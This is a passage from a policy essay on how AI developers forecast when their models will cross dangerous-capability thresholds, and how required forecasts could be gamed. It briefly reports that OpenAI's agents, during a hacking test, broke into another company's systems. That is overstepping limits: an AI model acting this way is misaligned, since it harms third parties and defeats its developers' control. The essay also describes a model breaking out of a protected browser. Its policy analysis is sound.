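| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026: could not rule it out for Astra | 1 September 2026: determined that Astra had reached it | 25 days |

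The first two warnings seem to have been right, but OpenAI had said only that its next few models "might" reach the level, which would have been true even if they had fallen short. OpenAI also issued the warnings so soon before the models came out that it probably had early versions to test. If so, the warnings were closer to provisional test results than to forecasts. One or two months' notice is enough for customers and officials to read an announcement, but not for a company to begin a long security upgrade.

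According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based its August warning on test results from "the past few days" and expert assessments, which had led it to this conclusion the night before. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence OpenAI then gathered. The model scored perfectly on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and during it the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra two days after the determination, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

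Astra also shows how disruptive it can be to start on safeguards late. On 7 August OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Eleven days later many of those activities were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

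This was due partly to the threshold and partly to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That incident, which did not involve Astra, led to a two-week pause in some training. Even so, OpenAI could have done part of the security work earlier if it had expected a Critical model by August and acted on that expectation.

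### A forecast the AI Office could check

OpenAI published its governance framework about three months before the determination. The framework's third tier for cyberattacks is defined in almost the same words as the Critical level. OpenAI had been treating models as High, which corresponds to the second tier, since February, so the third tier was the next cybersecurity tier for it to forecast under the Code. The public summary has no estimate, but the version for the AI Office should have one.

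If OpenAI did forecast when it would reach the tier, officials can compare that forecast with what happened. A 30% chance of reaching it by the end of 2026 would look fairly good. A range of 2028 to 2030 would give officials reason to ask what the company had missed and whether its forecasts for other risks had the same fault. One case would be weak evidence about the company's skill or honesty, but officials could also ask for OpenAI's internal estimates from the same months.

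They would first have to decide when the event happened. OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level on 7 August and made its determination on 1 September. That gap of less than four weeks hardly matters for a forecast measured in years, but the choice matters much more for biology. A forecast of when OpenAI would first treat a model as High came due in July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent. Because OpenAI did so only as a precaution, a forecast of when a model would demonstrably have the ability might have come due much later.

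A warning can also make its own confirmation more likely. Once a company has told the public that a capability level is near and has built the safeguards, treating the next model as if it had reached that level takes little extra effort. This is good for safety because the protections are in place, but it means that a warning followed by a precautionary decision is weak evidence of skill at prediction.

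### Thresholds that move

The threshold in a forecast may change before anyone checks the forecast. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The last version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and an earlier one clarified the threshold for AI research after readers found it ambiguous. A February forecast about the weapons threshold would have used a definition that was out of date three months later.

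Meta changed more in its April revision. Under its previous framework, a model generally had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to count as high or critical risk. Now a model usually needs only to "substantially contribute" to one, so models should reach these levels sooner. Meta also softened the consequences. It had promised to stop developing a critical-risk model, but now it may continue if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. For a high-risk model, it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

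These changes work in opposite directions. A lower bar would make an old forecast look too late, even if the forecaster was right about the technology. Softer consequences give a company less reason to deny that it has reached the bar. In April, Google added a set of lower "tracked" levels and merged its exploratory section on misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) with the one on AI research.

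Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds as people learn more about the risks. Anthropic said its new wording followed the threat more closely, and Meta's is stricter in one respect. But a forecast can be settled fairly only if someone keeps the original definition and applies it to the later model.

### What the record can show about gaming

The public record can't show whether developers skew their forecast dates, because the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta don't contain any. OpenAI's two warnings about future models don't help much either. Both came true. Assuming the two events were independent, the chance of that was 25% if "might" in the warnings meant a 50% chance, and 81% if it meant 90%, so the outcomes are only about three times as likely under the second reading. OpenAI also chose when to issue the warnings, and a company that warns only when it is nearly sure will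 have an excellent record without giving much notice.

The warnings are evidence that companies do not always play down danger. OpenAI publicly raised the possibility of a Critical model more than three weeks before it had settled the question. But no rule penalised it for speaking early, and doing so prepared customers for delays and restrictions, made the company look candid, and advertised a very capable model. A forecast filed with a regulator could be more awkward for the company, so the warnings are poor evidence of how candid companies will be when candour could harm them.

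One case offers some evidence of how companies behave as a threshold approaches, though it concerns safeguards rather than dates. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply for the first time. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that safeguards had to stop. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. The company described the change as minor, and it may have been a sensible correction made when staff had to put the standard into practice. The timing is equally consistent with Anthropic lowering the standard so that it could meet it in time. A company can appear ready on schedule by requiring less of its safeguards, and a regulator that tracked only the forecast date would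 have missed this change.

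## How well can anyone predict when a threshold will be reached?

A company that reaches a threshold two years before its forecast date may have deliberately forecast too late a date, or may have made an honest mistake. To judge which is more likely, a regulator needs to know how large honest errors are. The best guide is the record of academic researchers, survey panels, small nonprofits and others who had no duty to file a forecast and no safeguards to build if they predicted an early date. They had reputations at stake, but less reason than a developer to prefer a late date.

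### Extrapolating test scores

The simplest forecasting method is to plot the best models' scores on a test against their release dates and continue the curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six versions of this method and used one of them for its own forecasts.

1. Keep only the models that beat everything released before them.
2. Fit a straight line between these models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.
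3. Fit an S-shaped curve between the rating R and the score on the test of interest:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aR + b))

4. Read off the rating that the line gives for a future date, and convert it to a score.

The constants a and b come from past models. The curve is S-shaped because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

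A forecaster can also predict scores from the computing power used in training instead of the release date. This should suit a developer, which knows its own plans for computing power. But when the researchers fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, the typical error was about 10 percentage points using dates, against 20 using computing power. Some of these trials looked only two months ahead, so they give little idea of the error over a year or more.

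We can now check the longer forecasts. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026. Separately, 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey from the AI Digest, and the research group Epoch AI has analysed their answers. Most of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Trend forecast | Median survey forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
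|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | None | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey predicted results well on three of the five tests and tolerably on OSWorld. Both methods overestimated progress in fixing software and greatly underestimated progress in hacking, the test closest to a threshold in the safety frameworks.

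Regulators care about dates, so these errors are more useful to them in months. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best Cybench score to reach 90% around December 2026. An S-curve through that forecast and the one for January passes 82% in about July 2026. Models reached that score by the end of 2025, so the forecast was at least six months late. By the same method, the software forecast was up to three months early. The largest error was on RE-Bench, where the researchers expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but models did so about a year sooner.

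The researchers gave a 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033 for matching the experts on RE-Bench, and the outcome fell inside it. But a company that filed an interval of almost eight years would give officials little help in deciding when its safeguards should be ready. The researchers also warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the spread of "reasoning" models, which do more computation before answering.

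The survey's error on hacking arose because many forecasters adjusted their answers for underreporting by companies. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave and found that many expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, for fear of scrutiny.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

A test with a maximum score stops being informative once models score near the maximum. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure METR devised that has no maximum. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and hacking tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance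 of completing tasks that take professionals two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

Horizons have grown exponentially, which makes them easy to extrapolate. If the horizon doubles every D months, then

months until the target = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and a leading model's horizon was about 50 minutes. A 40-hour work week is 48 times as long, or 5.6 doublings, so at that rate models would have reached it in mid-2028. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported in November 2026 that recent models had reached about a work week and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The extrapolated date was therefore more than a year and a half too late. The comparison is rough because METR has changed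 its set of tasks since 2025, but those changes are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

Growth had sped up, so a forecast made in early 2025 from only the most recent models would have been more accurate. But that would have meant trusting a trend based on a few models over one based on six years of them, and either choice was reasonable at the time.

Forecasters also struggle to establish the starting point. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to help it work out the model's limit. METR (2026) noted in March that none of the roughly 230 tasks took a human more than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often made estimates uncertain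 by a factor of two in each direction. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest revision, came out on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks.

Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Tasks of 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than tasks of 2 minutes,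 so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose the best model's horizon is a work week, the doubling time is four months, and a threshold requires a work year, about 50 times as long. The formula then gives 23 months until the threshold is reached. The table changes one assumption at a time to show how these uncertainties affect the date.

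| Change in the assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| The current horizon is half or twice the measured one | 4 months later or earlier |
| The doubling time is 5.5 months | 8½ months later |
| The threshold requires three work years | 6 months later |

The last two changes are about as large as the revisions one expert made to his own estimates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon AI would need to reach that point, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

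Changing all three assumptions in the table to give later dates produces a forecast of 45 months. If the current horizon is twice the measured one and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the forecast is 17 months. A company could honestly choose any date in that range using the same public data, but it could also choose the date it preferred.

### Asking experts and trained forecasters

People have mostly been worse than trend lines at forecasting AI, even though they can take account of things a trend line leaves out, such as a planned change in training or a shortage of chips.

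In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 169 people about risks to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's report on the first results, covers 38 questions. Three were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and another was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average across these four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome a 25% chance, and the superforecasters 10%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 9% and 2%.

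The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Their errors on AI therefore don't seem to come from a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it was not clearly more accurate than the formula. The formula did well partly because some questions were about things that change slowly, unlike AI.

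The worst error was in biology, where the typical forecast for one ability was more than five years late. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would gain various abilities. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

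The experts misjudged what models could already do as much as they misjudged future progress. Models were probably already close to the threshold when the experts answered, and nobody had shown them a trend of scores on this new test. A developer that runs such a test on its own models every few months and forecasts honestly should make much smaller errors than the experts did.

But even when forecasters know a trend well, they may expect it to slow. In April and May 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked a large panel how long a task models would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to the old long-run trend and much longer than most recent estimates. On 8 May,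 before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, nearly matching the median expert's year-end forecast almost eight months early.

### A scenario that was too fast, then too slow

One prominent forecast overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. In April of that year, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone the scenario placed 20 months away would take about 31 months.

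Progress was slowest on fixing software. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. Its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the outset was also too high. OpenAI's revenue, though, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The group graded its own work and disclosed how much the grade depended on its choices. Without first grouping the predictions by subject, the mean score would have been 75% and the median 84%. Progress on task length was at 66% of the pace in a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's underlying model at the scenario's speed. Honest graders who knew the outcomes could therefore describe the same forecast as substantially wrong or nearly right.

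The direction then changed. By the summer of 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90%. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up caused by AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Now the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

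These forecasters publish their reasons and have no regulator to please, yet they moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. A one-year change in a company's estimate between annual updates is therefore not a sign of bad faith, and it would be less suspicious than an estimate that never changed.

### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts of test scores have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The exceptions are SWE-bench, where the trend method, the AI Digest's survey and *AI 2027* all predicted faster progress than occurred, and FrontierMath, where the survey was almost exactly right. Forecasts of what happens outside the tests have been both too low and too high. Survey respondents expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans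 to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Many of the forecasts that proved too late share a cause, so they amount to fewer independent errors than they seem to. In late 2024, developers found that they could improve models by training them to reason at length, which made every forecast based on earlier models less accurate. A forecaster who now adds a year's worth of extra progress to correct for past errors could easily overshoot, as *AI 2027* did in its first year.

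A company that wanted to reassure a regulator would predict too late a date, but many honest forecasters also did, so officials can't treat that error alone as evidence that the company skewed its forecast. They would learn more by comparing the forecast with what outsiders predicted at the same time. If everyone's date was a year too late, the company probably shared a common mistake. Officials would have more reason to question the company's forecast if it was two years too late while outsiders, who knew less about its models, were only a few months off.

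### From a test score to a threshold

Few thresholds are just a score on a public test. OpenAI's High level in biology, for instance, depends on how much a model helps novices. Forecasting when a model will reach it requires predicting how capable models will become, what those abilities will let people do, and when the company will decide that the definition applies.

Events in 2025 show how far apart these can be. By April, o3 had matched the best team of virologists on the written test. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution. Around the same time, the nonprofit Active Site was running an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to also use that summer's language models, including some with their biological safeguards removed.

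Access to the models made no measurable difference to how many people succeeded. About five people (6.6%) completed all three core tasks with the internet alone, compared with about four (5.2%) who also had the models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast for the group with models was 27%, or about 20 people. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters came closest at 16%, which was still about three times the actual figure.

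Experts' forecasts for a written virology test were years too late, and forecasters a few months later were much too optimistic about the practical skill that the test might seem to measure. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its results aren't evidence about the models of late 2026. But it shows why a developer can't treat the date of a test result as the date a threshold was reached.

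A company's determination that a model has reached a threshold is even harder to predict than the model's ability, because it also depends on the company's caution. The AI Digest's survey, one of the few direct tests, asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for models' autonomy would do the same, and 30% that the rating for biological and similar weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April.

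According to Epoch AI, forecasters were wrong about weapons mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid raising the rating, as they had expected companies to avoid reporting hacking scores. The laboratory trial casts some doubt on the first explanation, because forecasters who doubted that the models of mid-2025 could help novices make a weapon may have been right. Their forecasts of the rating could still be wrong because OpenAI raised it before it had proof.

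Thresholds for automating AI research have a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, which are based on tests, with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the test horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of capability. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, models would reach a given horizon on real work about 20 months after reaching it on tests. The delay would be longer if the gap is growing, as Naam argues.

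METR's November revision points to one reason for the gap. It added tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as writing code that runs, but they have more trouble when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. METR (2026) also warned in January that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes humans months requires collaboration, so reasonable extrapolations to that length can give quite different results.

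Forecasting is difficult even for people who see internal evidence that outsiders don't. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and reported that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If well-informed people can't measure the present more precisely than that, an honest forecast of when a company will cross a threshold defined by the speed of progress could easily be wrong by a year or more.

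## How could a required forecast distort what developers say and do?

An honest forecast can miss by a year or more, so a company could move its date by several months without lying, and nobody could prove it had done so. It can also change the threshold, the tests or the models to fit the date, and these changes can do more harm than a false date.

### Goodhart's law and its relatives

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials try to use them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. Campbell's law fits forecasts a little better, because it covers damage to the work as well as to the number. A company under pressure might report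 a less accurate date and also do worse testing.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, three of which can mislead a regulator even if every company is honest.

"Regressional" Goodhart comes from noise in the forecasts. Suppose companies' forecasts average 24 months, and half of the variance among them reflects real differences and half is error. If one company forecasts 12 months, the best guess at its true date is about 18 months, because an unusually early forecast is probably early partly by mistake. Officials who inspect the companies with the earliest dates will find many of them further from the threshold than they forecast.

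"Extremal" Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among ordinary forecasts, a later date may well indicate a weaker model, but a date of 2045 more likely indicates that the company has set its next tier absurdly high. "Causal" Goodhart can occur when the regulator tries to change the forecast directly. If officials press a company to replace a date they find implausible, the new date mostly reflects the officials' own opinion.

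In "adversarial" Goodhart, someone with different aims games the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Adversarial Goodhart is the main worry with required forecasts, because the company makes the forecast and also controls much of what the forecast describes.

The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how far it can drift from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if very large gaps between the measure and the goal are rare, pushing too hard on the measure only stops helping, but if they are common enough, it can make things worse. By analogy, a company that can only adjust its assumptions may move its forecast date by months, while one that can rewrite the threshold for a dangerous capability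 may move it by years.

### Pressure in both directions

A company that forecasts a late date for a dangerous capability faces fewer questions and can postpone expensive safeguards. If it forecasts an early date and has no safeguards to match, Measure 4.2 of the EU Code could oblige it to act.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes a similar pressure inside Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of the company's policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that, within two years, its models would cross thresholds that seemed to require security against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as burdensome. He felt that the company's risk assessment was "subject to distortive pressure". The policy was voluntary and nobody could fine Anthropic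 for breaking it, so the pressure must have come largely from the burden of the safeguards.

Other pressures favour early dates. Investors may pay more for a company that expects very capable models soon, and ambitious researchers may prefer to work there. A company that warns early looks candid, and if the capability arrives late, it can say it was being careful. In *Deceiving Two Masters*, Feller and Schäfer model a manager who manipulates financial reports to look talented to employers, and a chief scientist might choose a bold date for the same reason. But if nothing happens, a company that issues a series of early forecasts could get a reputation for crying wolf. Karnofsky feared that a company would give the same impression if it slowed down alone before it had compelling evidence of danger.

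The incentive to forecast early or late probably differs between thresholds. Few customers want a model that helps novices make biological weapons, so a company gains little from forecasting one soon. A model that can automate AI research is close to what investors are paying for. Hacking is somewhere in between, because the same skill helps defenders. A single company could therefore predict dangerous biological capabilities too late and AI research capabilities too early, and an official who corrected both forecasts in the same direction would make one of them worse.

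### Six ways to distort a forecast

The simplest distortion is to shade the forecast date. In the previous section's example, the same public data supported forecasts of anywhere from 17 to 45 months, depending on three assumptions. If managers ask their staff to recheck the assumptions only when the date is inconvenient, the forecast will be biased even though each choice is defensible.

A company can also forecast a range so wide that the result is almost certain to fall inside it. Requiring the company to state the probability that the result will fall in that range doesn't solve the problem, because it can say 80% when it privately believes 99%.

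Redefining the threshold can move a forecast date much further. Before February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. As Williams and Freund explain, the new policy replaced this with what had been the test for the level above, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The change would have pushed back any forecast date for the "next threshold", even though the models were the same. Anthropic had published no such forecast, so this is not evidence that it was trying to move one.

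A company can also leave a threshold undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that listed some worrying capabilities and left their thresholds to "a future iteration of this policy". Until those thresholds are defined, nobody can forecast when a model will cross them. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The same objection applies to a forecast if the company can change what it was forecasting.

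Developers can change the date of the determination by testing less hard or later. A model's score depends on how much time and skill testers put into drawing out its abilities. The Code requires lighter tests between full assessments, but in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, companies can tie these to time, training compute, stages of development or who has access to the model.

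The evidence is often so ambiguous that a company could defend a wide range of forecast dates. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and more than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A less cautious company could have spent that time waiting for proof instead of adding safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers disclosed their doubts about new models in 2025, but such a count would miss any company that kept its doubts private.

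A company can make its forecast come true by changing the pace of development. It can postpone training on hacking tasks so that its models don't reach the cyber tier before the forecast date, or it can rush to reach a tier on schedule because its staff have started to treat the date as a deadline. Once the forecast becomes a target, its accuracy is no longer evidence that the company can predict well.

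Finally, a company can copy its rivals' dates, since a wrong forecast is less embarrassing when others made the same one. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own. Forecast dates could spread the same way. If five companies have independent errors of about 12 months each, the average of their forecasts will typically be off by about five months. If four of them copy the fifth, the average will still be off by about 12 months, but officials will appear to have five independent forecasts.

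The table gives a sign of each kind of distortion. None of the signs is proof, because each also has an honest explanation.

| Distortion | What an official might notice | An honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shading the date | Chip orders, security plans or statements to investors imply a different date | The company is preparing for more than one outcome |
| Widening the range | Far more than 80% of outcomes fall inside "80%" ranges | Luck, since ten out of ten would happen about 11% of the time |
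| Redefining the threshold | The definition changes shortly before the forecast date, and the company gives no estimate under the old one | Experts learned more about the threat |
| Testing less hard or later | Outside testers get much higher scores from the same model | The outsiders found a new method |
| Changing the pace | One dangerous skill stalls or jumps near the date while general ability grows steadily | The company changed its product plans, or slowed down for safety |
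| Copying rivals | Dates sit closer together than the stated uncertainty would suggest, and move together | Everyone used the same public evidence |

### A model of a graded forecast

It might seem that a regulator could prevent most of this by grading forecasts strictly. A small model shows why that isn't enough.

Suppose a company knows that its models will cross a threshold in t months. It reports a forecast of r months, and it can delay its determination by m months, for instance by testing late. Outsiders see the report r and the determination at t + m, but not t. The company chooses r and m to minimise

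a(r − t − m)² + cm² − br

The first term is what the company loses from a visible miss, which is the gap between the forecast and the determination. A higher a means harsher grading. The second term is what the company loses by delaying the determination, including the risk that an outside tester or an employee will expose the delay. In the last term, b is what the company gains from each extra month of reassurance.

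At the minimum, a small change in r or m makes no difference to the total. This gives two conditions:

2a(r − t − m) = b

2cm = 2a(r − t − m)

The delay is therefore m = b/(2c), the visible miss is b/(2a), and the reported date is later than the true date by their sum. The table shows the results when the true date is 12 months away and b is 6.

| | Report | Determination | Hidden delay | Visible miss |
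|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 1 | 18 months | 15 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Harsher grading: a = 3, c = 1 | 16 months | 15 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Costlier delay: a = 1, c = 3 | 16 months | 13 months | 1 month | 3 months |

Harsher grading makes the company look like a much better forecaster, but the determination is still three months late. This is because the company can always forecast a date one month later and delay the determination by one more month, which leaves the visible forecast error unchanged. It will keep doing so until the disadvantage of another month's delay equals the benefit of another month of reassurance, and the harshness of the grading affects neither. With extremely harsh grading, the company would forecast 15 months, announce at 15 months that its model had crossed the threshold, and have a perfect record, although the model had crossed it at 12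 months.

Only a higher c shortens the delay. But an official who looked only at accuracy would think the company in the bottom row, which missed by three months, was doing worse than the company in the middle row.

If the company prefers to look early, b is negative and the effects reverse. With b = −6 and the original costs, the company reports a forecast of 6 months and announces at month 9 that it has reached the threshold, three months before its model does. This wastes money, but the safeguards may be ready in time.

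### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the company knows the true date, which no real company does. Suppose the company expects 12 months when it files the forecast, and decides how long to delay the determination after it learns the true date. Its best forecast to report is still 18 months with mild grading (a = 1) and 16 months with harsh grading (a = 3). If AI models reach the threshold after only 8 months, the company delays by 5 months under mild grading and 6 months under harsh grading. If they reach it after 16 months, the company delays by 1 month under mild grading and not at all under harsh grading. The average delay is the same under both, but harsher grading lengthens the delay in the more dangerous case, when AI models improve faster than expected.

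The model also treats all delays alike. A company that postpones only the paperwork may have a dangerous AI model without adequate safeguards for three months, whereas if it slows its training, no such AI model exists during that time. Officials should worry about delayed paperwork and might welcome slower training, although both produce the same forecast record.

A company probably doesn't gain the same benefit from reassurance with each month it adds to its forecast. If officials start asking about safeguards when the forecast date is less than a year away, a company gains much more by moving its date from 11 months away to 13 than from 30 to 32. We would then expect many forecasts of just over 12 months, and some companies to still be forecasting just over 12 months a year later.

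### What a sceptical reader can correct

The model assumes that readers take the report at face value. If officials knew the company's costs and motives, they could subtract six months from its report of 18 months and get its real estimate of 12. The company would still have to exaggerate, because officials would take an honest report of 12 months to mean 6.

Officials can't subtract the bias from a forecast if they don't know the company's motive. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, summarises a model that Fischer and Verrecchia published in 2000, in which investors can't see what a manager hopes to gain from a profit report and so can't fully adjust for its bias. In the AI example, suppose that three companies each report 18 months. The one that gains from late dates (b = 6) has a true date of 12 months, the one with no motive (b = 0) has a true date of 18, and the one that gains from early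 dates (b = −6) has a true date of 24. Officials can't tell which company is which. They would be much better off if every report had the same known six-month bias, because they could subtract it.

Harsher grading helps with this problem. When a is 3, the three true dates are 14, 18 and 22 months, so officials learn more from a report of 18 than they did before.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that adding a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first. If a company gains from giving regulators late dates and gains equally from giving investors early ones, having to publish a single date removes its reason to distort the date in either direction. Under the Code, the company can instead tell the AI Office one date in confidence and hint at another to investors. But a company that would give officials an honest date in private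 might distort it if investors were going to read it too.

The model does not work for forecasts that nobody grades. If a is zero, the company can report any date, and the model wrongly assumes that officials will believe it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this situation, now called cheap talk, where the speaker faces no penalty for a false statement but the listener knows that the speaker has an interest in the outcome. They found that the speaker's statements reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth.

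For example, suppose officials think that all dates in the next 48 months are equally likely. They want to act on the true date, but the company wants them to act as if it were six months later. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the date officials act on and the date that side prefers, the most the company can credibly convey is whether the date is within 12 months or later. Officials who hear "within 12 months" will act as if the date is 6 months away, the middle of that range, and those who hear "later" will act as if it is 30 months away. A company whose true date is 9 months away would like officials to act as if it were 15. It tells the truth because 6 is closer to 15 than 30 is. If the true date is 12 months away, the company would like officials to act as if it were 18, which is equally far from 6 and 30, so the boundary is at 12 months.

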